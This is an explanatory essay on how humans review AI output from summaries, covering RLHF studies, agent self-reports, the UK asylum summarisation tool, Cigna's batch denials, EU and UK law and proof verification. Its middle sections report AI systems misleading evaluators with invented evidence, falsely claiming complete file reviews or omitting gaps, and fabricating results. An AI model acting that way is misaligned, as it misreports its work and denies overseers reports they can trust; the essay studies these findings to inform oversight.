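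Lang and colleagues also tried telling the learning algorithm what the rater could see. In three of four simulated cases, this produced the truly best behaviour where standard RLHF had not. But the method requires a model of the rater's beliefs, and even a perfect model can't distinguish outcomes that always look the same to the rater.

### An experiment with human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. They trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In the second, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge the program and could run it on their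 own test cases.

Evaluators approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after RLHF, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. On the question task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they were not trying less hard. The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and some of their faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote.

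These results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task never saw the passage. The models that answered the questions saw only the beginning of the passage during training, and 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to find the right answer. The models could therefore learn to sound convincing but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

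Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two question settings, with the full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

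In a reply published with the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues said that such truncation is common and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The original paper didn't mention this, so its experiment is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. But a rater who judges an argument without the source is in much the same position as the agency's official, so the experiment suggests what training on that official's approval might produce. The corrected run suggests that access to the source matters a great deal, but it changed what both models could see, so it can't isolate the effect of a better-informed rater.

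### Agents' reports on their own work

The agents in use in 2026 do much longer jobs than the models in that experiment, and people often learn what an agent did from its final report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues checked such reports against the agents' traces in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as a billing program or a set of mathematical proofs, and to state how they had scoped the review. Every collection could fit in the model's context window. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context.

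The agents failed to cover every file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs (about 55% of all runs), they wrote misleading reports, either claiming a complete review or not mentioning the gap. The table gives results for five of the models and for all twelve together, as shares of all runs.

| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
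|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| All twelve | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Gemini refused three of the five tasks, so its figures come from only 40 runs. Grok rarely made an explicit false claim but often failed to mention the gap, so a test that looked only for false statements would make it seem much more reliable than it was.

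The false claims concealed missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. If the agency's model skipped 10,000 of its 100,000 files but reported on all of them, the official would not know that.

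In a further experiment, the researchers required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to other agents. This raised coverage, but when a review remained incomplete, the report still didn't disclose the gap 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers used only five scenarios, which they designed to be demanding because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made Anthropic's models look worse. Gong and colleagues found a far lower mismatch rate, 1.7%, in descriptions of real code changes, though that is probably an underestimate. The two studies measure different things, but the gap between their rates suggests that misreporting is much more common when a job is long and tedious.

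Other sources describe the forms of unfaithful reporting more than its frequency. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts 339 false or unsupported claims into four categories: misreported observations, misattributed evidence, overstated success and faulty technical explanations. Some of the overstated claims appeared alongside real edits and passing checks, which would make them harder to notice.

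*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on agents that do scientific research, cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases its researchers inspected. It also mentions two case studies from 2026 in which agents reported real results selectively instead of inventing them. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. This figure does not measure how many sessions contained an inaccurate self-report.

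Developers have acknowledged the problem too. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards (safety reports) that Anthropic publishes with its Claude 5 models include a score for false claims that a task is complete. Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on other agents' claims to users without verifying them. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

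### Causes and honesty training

Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. One is that graders reward convincing reports because they can't tell whether the work was done, much as in Lang and colleagues' model. The other is that training tasks may be so easy that the agent always does the work it reports. The agent would then earn the same reward whether it learned to finish tasks or to announce that it had finished, even if graders never rewarded a false report. The difference would show only on later tasks that take more effort to finish.

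Some evidence suggests that changing the reward helps. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI traced to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI says it reduced the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and when these models were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often.

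The GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI's change, yet their reports were misleading in 94% of the incomplete reviews. This doesn't show that honesty training failed, since nobody gave o3 the same files to review. An agent may also learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it skipped part of a possible one. The rate varies a good deal between current models, and Claude Opus 5 had the lowest of the twelve, at 59%. Capability doesn't seem to explain the variation, because within the Claude and GPT families the more capable models were no more candid about incomplete work.

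Good behaviour in conversation may not carry over to long tasks. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a model learned to exploit flawed rewards in coding tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Standard safety training removed the misalignment in chat-like tests but not when the model worked as an agent. Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction will be enough, and recommend measuring honesty by comparing each report with the full trace. A grader who sees only the final report can't reward an agent that read the files more than one that only claims it did.

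## How people review when they see only a summary

People who approve an AI system's work usually see its conclusion before forming their own. They tend to start from that conclusion, ask whether it looks plausible instead of whether it is true, and open the source data only when something seems odd, so they miss errors that look normal. The evidence for these steps comes from different groups, mainly radiologists, software developers and biologists, and is stronger for some steps than for others.

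### Starting from the recommendation

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion one sees. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before making up their own minds. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for abnormalities in X-rays of animals. Some saw the AI's findings straight away, while others had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Answering first therefore protects reviewers from some bad advice but also leads them to ignore some good advice. The agency's official can't form an independent view of an application first, because the report doesn't describe it.

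AI advice can also make people pay less attention to other evidence. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, radiologists assessed chest X-rays with varying access to an AI prediction and to the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen. The researchers compared the assessments with a benchmark that used all the information. Without the AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable. When the radiologists had both, this pattern reversed, and their assessments were further from the benchmark in those cases.

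Some loss of interest in the history is rational. Someone with two equally precise sources should give each half the weight, and if one becomes twice as precise, the other's share should fall to a third. But the value the radiologists got from the history fell by about 2.6 times as much as this reasoning would justify. They seem to have worked as hard as before while engaging less with the history and staying closer to the AI's prediction. Only the most skilled group avoided this loss. If the same happens with summaries, attaching the full file to a summary won't ensure the reviewer gives it proper attention.

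Other evidence suggests that radiologists trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions less weight than they deserved. The predictions didn't improve performance on average, though contextual information did. The radiologists also treated the prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, so they counted some of the same evidence twice.

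The two findings can both be true, because people can move towards advice and still not move far enough. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalysed the data from that experiment and found that the advice moved the radiologists' stated beliefs towards it. The radiologists could also see the X-ray, whereas the agency's official can compare the recommendation only with general expectations.

### Judging plausibility instead of truth

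Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers had adopted four shortcuts for reviewing finished work:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed outputs, explanations and change summaries for signs of trouble.
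- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Each shortcut replaces a hard question with an easier one. An agent can write a sensible plan and then not follow it, and tests catch only the faults their author thought of. One developer would look over the agent's explanation and its changes to see that "it did the right thing based on what it said". This compares one thing the agent produced with another, much like the checks in the insurance illustration.

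More careful reading doesn't always help. Another developer shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." The developer had access to all the code but didn't know enough to judge more than its appearance. A third gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is only reassuring if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

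Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because agents produce more code than people can read closely. The study relied on interviews, so it couldn't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most of the tasks were small. But the developers were experts with good tools and access to the code, and reviewers with worse tools or less access would probably find the work harder.

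Good writing makes the problem worse. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent prose or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

Judging plausibility works better when the reviewer knows what a correct result must look like. In the fruit fly laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, the lead researcher checked one analysis by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so two lines that rose and fell together would immediately show a mistake. But the plot wouldn't reveal the one-frame labelling error described earlier, because the lines would still alternate. Even an expert looking at real measurements could miss that error without a check designed to find it.

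### Opening the source when something looks odd

The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study rarely watched their agents work, and most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning. They became suspicious when a run took unusually long or a conversation went on for too many turns. But one developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on that developer's understanding of the code. Others let an agent "run wild" on a prototype they needed only for a demonstration.

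Investigating whatever looks odd is a sensible use of limited time, but it can give a false impression of how many errors remain. Suppose the agency's model is wrong in 2,000 of its 100,000 cases. The official, who can open any file, reads the 5,000 that look odd and finds 600 errors. This takes about 690 hours and finds errors six times as often as opening files at random would. But 1,400 errors remain among the 95,000 cases that looked normal, and the official's review gives no way to estimate that number. An official who assumed that errors always look odd would wrongly conclude that none were left.

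Passi and Singh argue that an agent that is usually right is harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a system does more, and so are less prepared when they need to step in. Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face one approval prompt after another stop paying close attention. Few reviewers would notice this inattention in themselves, but an organisation can detect it by planting known mistakes in the queue.

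### The Home Office asylum pilot

The UK Home Office has tested AI summaries on officials who decide asylum claims. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS), which uses a language model to condense asylum interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more.

The pilot ran in two eight-week phases in 2024, both in the same two decision-making units. In the first phase, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 did not. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Across both phases, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

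Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, or 32%. That works out to about 49 minutes per case, compared with 72 minutes without it.

Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it. They withdrew 9% because of inaccuracies or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases as usual. The remaining summaries had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result, presumably because they had to search the transcript themselves to check a claim.

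Twenty-six caseworkers answered a survey after the first phase. About 20 of them (77%) said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only about 11 (42%) said it gave them the right amount of information, and about 6 (23%) were not fully confident in it. Only six people answered after the second phase, so the Home Office left their answers out.

Assessors then reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups. A similar proportion passed in each group, and none of the reasons given for failures concerned the tool. In 11 interviews, nobody thought the summaries had influenced their decisions.

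### What so small a pilot can show

The pilot is reasonable evidence that caseworkers found the summaries useful and believed they saved time. The timings came from the caseworkers' own logs, and the Home Office chose the two units because they were available, so the true saving elsewhere could be larger or smaller.

The pilot shows much less about decision quality. The evaluation doesn't give the size of the dip sample, but by a rough calculation, even a review of all 429 logged cases could have missed a harmful effect of almost seven percentage points. If one decision in ten normally fails a quality check, chance alone could easily produce a gap that large between groups of 334 and 95. An effect of that size would mean nearly 7,000 more faulty decisions in a batch of 100,000. The Home Office recommended a full evaluation after deployment.

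The interviews also can't establish whether the summaries influenced the caseworkers. The caseworkers said they didn't, and may have been right, but people may not notice when their attention has shifted away from part of the evidence. The INSEAD researchers looked at what radiologists did, which is better evidence of such a shift than the radiologists' own accounts would be.

The pilot also tested only summaries that a specialist had approved, so it provides no evidence about what caseworkers do with the 9% that specialists rejected. If the agency used a similar tool without the specialists' check, about 9,000 of its 100,000 cases would come with a flawed summary. If caseworkers noticed two-thirds of the flaws, they would still rely on about 3,000 flawed summaries. Some of those flaws would not affect the decision, but the pilot can't be used to estimate how many because it excluded them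 all. Keeping the check would prevent most of this harm, but comparing every summary with its transcript would take up some or all of the time saved.

### The tool in live use

The tool became operational on 27 April 2026, the responsible minister, Norris, told Parliament the next day. In an earlier answer, on 20 April, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, had listed it among the tools "in use" but also written that the Home Office had not yet rolled it out operationally. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, also dates the rollout to all asylum caseworkers to April in its briefing of 12 October 2026, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, and calls for the Home Office to suspend the tool.

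The government's main reply to critics is that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim. Norris added that regular quality checks assess whether caseworkers have considered every document submitted to support the claim. A Home Office spokesperson told WIRED in October that caseworkers can't use the tools in isolation and that the department would publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspectorate was considering an investigation and had already found the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools to be "varied".

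Caseworkers who read the whole transcript avoid context collapse, but Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, point out that no rule requires them to check the summary against it. Applicants can't check the summary either, because the Home Office doesn't tell them about the tool or let them see or correct what it produces. Alsherif and Deen also argue that a human signature is an inadequate safeguard when the tool has already shaped what the signer reads. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and rights, made a similar point before the rollout, in Context's 2025 article *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*.

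Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the 23-minute saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This doesn't quite follow, because someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the transcript faster. The Home Office says the tool is partly meant to help caseworkers return to cases they have seen before. The evaluation didn't record how much of each transcript people read, so it can't show which explanation is right.

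Working conditions may make it hard for decision-makers to fulfil their duty to read everything. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports that inspectors of asylum casework found that management focused on productivity, training was compressed and quality assurance was limited. Decision-makers were leaving at a rate of 42.2% a year, typically after about 11 months. The figures cover April 2024 to May 2025, before the tool was rolled out, so they describe the conditions it was introduced into, not its effects.

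After the rollout, the Home Office stopped checking every summary. Illingworth cites its replies to freedom of information requests, which show that specialists had checked 203 summaries. They passed 139 and failed 45 (22%). The published figures don't explain the other 19. Of 56 summaries that went to a second review, 30 failed again. Even if only those 30 are counted, about 15% of the sample was faulty.

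| | Pilot in 2024 | Live use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before use | 203, or about 0.3% of the estimated total |
| Failed | 9% | 22% at first review |
| Grounds for failing | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or poor factual consistency |

The error rate may have risen since the pilot, as Open Rights Group concludes, but the two figures use different criteria, and it isn't clear how the specialists chose the 203. The 0.3% is also an estimate, because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool has written. Illingworth multiplied an average of 17,515 cases a month by four to get about 70,000.

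The new criteria are worrying because a summary can't fail for leaving out the most important facts, even though the specialists score it on this. A summary could pass without the one fact that supports someone's claim, as long as it was otherwise consistent and useful for getting to know the case. The 22% may therefore understate the problem.

Caseworkers can report faulty summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If 15% of 70,000 summaries were faulty, caseworkers would have received more than 10,000 faulty ones. Illingworth rightly cautions that voluntary channels always under-report, so the gap doesn't prove that caseworkers failed to notice the faults. But it does mean that the Home Office can't treat so few reports as evidence that the summaries are accurate.

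### Approval in seconds at Cigna

In some systems, reviewers barely look at even the summary. In 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for the news organisation ProPublica, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, that the US health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to check some claims. The program compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it. When they didn't match, a company doctor could sign off the denials in batches without opening the patients' records.

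Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At a normal reading speed, a person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds.

PxDx shows that every case can have a qualified person's approval on file even though nobody considered the cases individually. The speed doesn't show that the denials were wrong, since a mismatch may have been a valid reason not to pay. PxDx was also a simple matching program, not a language model, so the case isn't evidence about the accuracy of AI summaries. Cigna disputed the account and said the program sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said that PxDx denied nobody care because the reviews took place after treatment, but patients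 could still be left with the bill.

A congressional committee questioned Cigna about the practice, and patients in California sued the company in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed. Since January 2025, California law has allowed only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. A review of 1.2 seconds is too short for that person to consider the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, as the law requires.

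### What the law requires of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay alert to anomalies and automation bias, understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The Act's high-risk uses include helping authorities examine asylum applications and decide who is eligible for public benefits, so the Act would probably cover the invented agency if that agency were in the EU. It doesn't apply to the Home Office's use of ACS within the UK.

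These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as asylum and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

A provider might also argue that a summariser isn't high-risk, because the Act exempts some systems that only carry out a preparatory task for an assessment and pose no significant risk to people's rights. That exemption fits summarisers poorly when the reviewer reads only the summary, because leaving out the decisive fact can change the outcome just as a bad recommendation can.

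Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. In their guidance, European regulators say that token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from this rule. They say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

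In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The court did not rule on prose summaries, but a score is a very short summary. By analogy, an agency can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an official sign off on every recommendation in a model's report.

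The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act allows such decisions more widely than the EU does, provided people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as religion, health and political opinions, which asylum interviews often contain.

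The published arguments about ACS cover more than this test. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) concluded that the Home Office's use of the tools was likely unlawful, partly because the department hadn't followed the government's AI guidance and partly because applicants may be unable to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data. The opinion is advice commissioned by a campaigning organisation, not a court ruling.

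### Whether a summary alone could be enough

The official who approves 100,000 applications from a 1,000-word report would probably fail both tests. They can't consider the relevant data about each applicant, because the report describes almost none of them. On the Article 14 test, they might notice an anomaly in the totals, but they wouldn't detect a wrong decision in an individual case or have any basis for reversing it.

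A separate digest of each file is a harder case. An official who reads it, has the authority to refuse, and sometimes does refuse is more than a rubber stamp. If the digest contained everything relevant, the official could arguably satisfy the European guidance without opening the file. But they can't tell from the digest whether it is complete, and the guidance refers to the data itself. The safer reading is that a digest can help someone exercise judgement but can't be the only thing they are able to see. Article 14 supports this reading, since an overseer can hardly detect that a digest omits a fact without access to the file.

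Access may not be enough either if reviewers never use it. The Home Office's rule that caseworkers read everything would probably satisfy both tests if caseworkers follow it. However, the Home Office's published quality checks provide little evidence of how closely caseworkers compare the summary with the transcript. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR specifies how many files a reviewer must open or how long they must spend on each.

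## How much must be read to verify a claim

The number of files the official must open depends on the report's claim about them. One file is enough to settle some claims about the whole batch, but others require the official to either read every file or trust the report.

### Existence, universal and proportion claims

Suppose the model reports that at least one of the 100,000 files contains a violation, such as an applicant who already receives the same benefit under another name. The model can identify the file, and the official can read it in a little over eight minutes. If the violation is there, the claim is true whatever the other 99,999 files contain, and the official doesn't need to trust the model.

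If the report says that no file contains a violation, the model can't point to any one file as proof. Finding 99,999 of 100,000 files clean would not establish the claim, because the last one could contain a violation.

A claim that about 12% of the files fail some test takes far less reading to check. If the official draws 1,000 files at random and 120 of them fail, the share in the whole batch is very probably within two percentage points of 12%, with roughly a one-in-twenty chance that it lies outside that range. Reading the sample takes about 139 hours instead of 13,900, and 1,000 files would give nearly the same precision for a batch of ten million. The official must draw the sample, because a model that drew it could choose files that support its report.

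Query complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how much of an input one has to read to answer a question about it. The batch can be written as a string of 100,000 digits, with a 1 for each file that contains a violation and a 0 for each file that doesn't. A certificate for a claim is a set of positions whose digits settle the claim, whatever the remaining digits are. Certificate complexity is the size of the smallest certificate for whichever string needs the most digits. For the claim "at least one file contains a violation", a single 1 is enough to prove it true, but proving it false takes all 100,000 digits.

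The table gives the reading needed to confirm different claims when they are true.

| Claim | Files to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| At least one file contains a violation | 1 | 8 minutes |
| About 12% do (within two points, with 95% confidence) | 1,000, drawn at random | 139 hours |
| At least 12,000 do | 12,000 | 1,670 hours |
| At most 12,000 do | 88,000 | 12,200 hours |
| Exactly 12,000 do | 100,000 | 13,900 hours |
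| None does | 100,000 | 13,900 hours |

The official could therefore save thousands of hours by asking for a report that gives "about 12%" instead of "12,000", if an approximate figure is enough for the decision.

The same asymmetry exists within a single file. If the model refuses an applicant because the file contains no proof of income, one payslip proves the model wrong, but the official must read all 2,000 words to confirm the reason. If the model cites a payslip in the file, the official only has to turn to the right page to check. "This summary leaves out nothing that matters" is also a universal claim about the source data, so reviewers find it harder to rule out omissions than to confirm the statements in a summary.

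### Why the limit applies to machines too

Suppose someone has read 99,999 of 100,000 files and found no violation. What they have read is the same whether or not the last file contains one, so they must give the same answer in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them. This is true of any person or language model, however fast or intelligent.

Choosing files at random doesn't remove the limit. If a batch of 100,000 files contains one violation, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them has a 1% chance of finding it and would have to read half the batch for a 50% chance.

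A machine can read all 100,000 files, but whether this helps the official depends on the kind of violation. If the violation is, for example, a date of birth later than the date of application, a short program can test every file, and the official only has to check the program and the dates it uses. If finding the violation takes judgement, the agency needs a language model, and the model's report that it read every file and found no violations is another claim that the official can't easily check. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often made false claims of this kind.

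### Proofs that a weak verifier can check

Someone who can question a claim's author can sometimes check the claim much better than someone who can only read files. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power exchanges messages with a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but will very probably fail to convince it of a false one, whatever answers it gives.

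A well-known example from the 1980s involves two networks, each with 20 points joined by lines. The prover claims that the networks differ, meaning that none of the more than two quintillion possible relabellings of the points turns one into the other. To test this, the verifier secretly picks one of the networks by tossing a coin, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same apart from their labels, because the shuffled copy then gives no information about the coin toss. If the test is repeated 20 times with a new toss each time, a prover making a false claim has less than a one in a million chance of answering correctly every time.

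Probabilistically checkable proofs achieve something similar without a conversation. The prover writes the proof in a longer form, and the verifier reads only a few symbols at random places. This form spreads the effects of any error through the whole text, so a brief random check has a good chance of detecting it. Case files lack this property, because a violation in one file leaves the others unchanged.

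These methods mainly save computation, and the verifier usually still needs the input. In the network example, the verifier had both networks in full. The official would need the case files, or a short digital fingerprint of them that someone trustworthy had computed when the files arrived.

With such a fingerprint, the company that supplies the agency's software could use a cryptographic version of these proofs to show that a particular model processed exactly those 100,000 files and produced exactly those recommendations. This would expose a supplier that skipped 10,000 files or substituted a cheaper model. However, producing the proof takes far more computing power than running the model.

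The proof would cover only a computation that someone has specified exactly, such as checking whether an income figure is below the limit. It would not show that the recommendations were right, because most judgements about case files, such as whether an applicant has a credible explanation for a missing payslip, are not computations of this kind. Debate between AI systems is one attempt to adapt interactive proofs to such judgements.

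### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics, where people can specify claims exactly, also had a problem of volume. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families.

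Confirming a proof requires checking every step, because a single invalid step can refute it. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722 because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that OpenAI also revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts don't give an error rate for the collection, since nobody had checked all 722 or a random sample.

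For some of the results, a computer has checked every step. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so explicitly that a small program, called the kernel, can test each step against fixed rules. Someone who trusts the kernel doesn't have to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it. For an earlier set of ten results, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the same model found the arguments and translated them into Lean. This is less of a concern because the kernel applies the same rules to every proof.

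A person must still read the formal statement of the theorem, the definitions behind it and any unproved assumptions. The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the paper's claim. For example, Lean treats any number divided by zero as zero, so a formula may mean something unexpected if its author forgets to exclude that case. If a mistake in a definition means that no object can satisfy it, a theorem about all such objects is trivially true.

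Even if the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the published one. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and released a Lean version with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that the Lean code is not a faithful translation of OpenAI's paper. In Lemma 8.6, for example, OpenAI's paper claims a stronger estimate than the one in the Lean code it cites. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

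If Hansen is right, people who only want to know whether the result is true can rely on the code, but mathematicians who want to understand the argument or reuse Lemma 8.6 can't assume that Lean has checked the version in the paper. Like the agency's official, they have a readable account that may not match the material it is supposed to represent.

By late November, about 42% of the main results in the October collection had Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, roughly 216 results still depended on ordinary review. OpenAI has warned that some of these may contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones.

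Ordinary review has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts linked to his field, number theory, and found seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said just going through the list of abstracts was overwhelming. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

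An earlier test suggests why this review matters. In February 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such work is hard to verify without expert review. After experts commented, OpenAI considered at least five attempts likely to be correct but had lost confidence in one it had previously believed, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported. The model behind the October results is newer, so its error rate may be quite different.

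In late October, OpenAI announced that a model had also proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI has withheld it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it, and until then nobody else can check the claim.

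The independent group that OpenAI consulted about the October release asks AI companies to publish formal proofs wherever possible. As Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes, the group does not endorse the results and says that people still need to understand machine-made arguments.

### Attention per item

When no certificate or machine-checked proof can replace reading, the depth of review depends on how much time reviewers have. The average time available per item is total reviewer hours divided by the number of items. An official who works 2,000 hours a year and must review 100,000 files of 2,000 words each has 72 seconds per file, enough to read about 290 words. If the number of files doubles without more reviewers, the time per file falls to 36 seconds.

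Volume is already growing in some fields. *Flow-by-Flow* reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, a surge that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

The best evidence of what happens next comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared code.

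The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level while the number of reviewers rose by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
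| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

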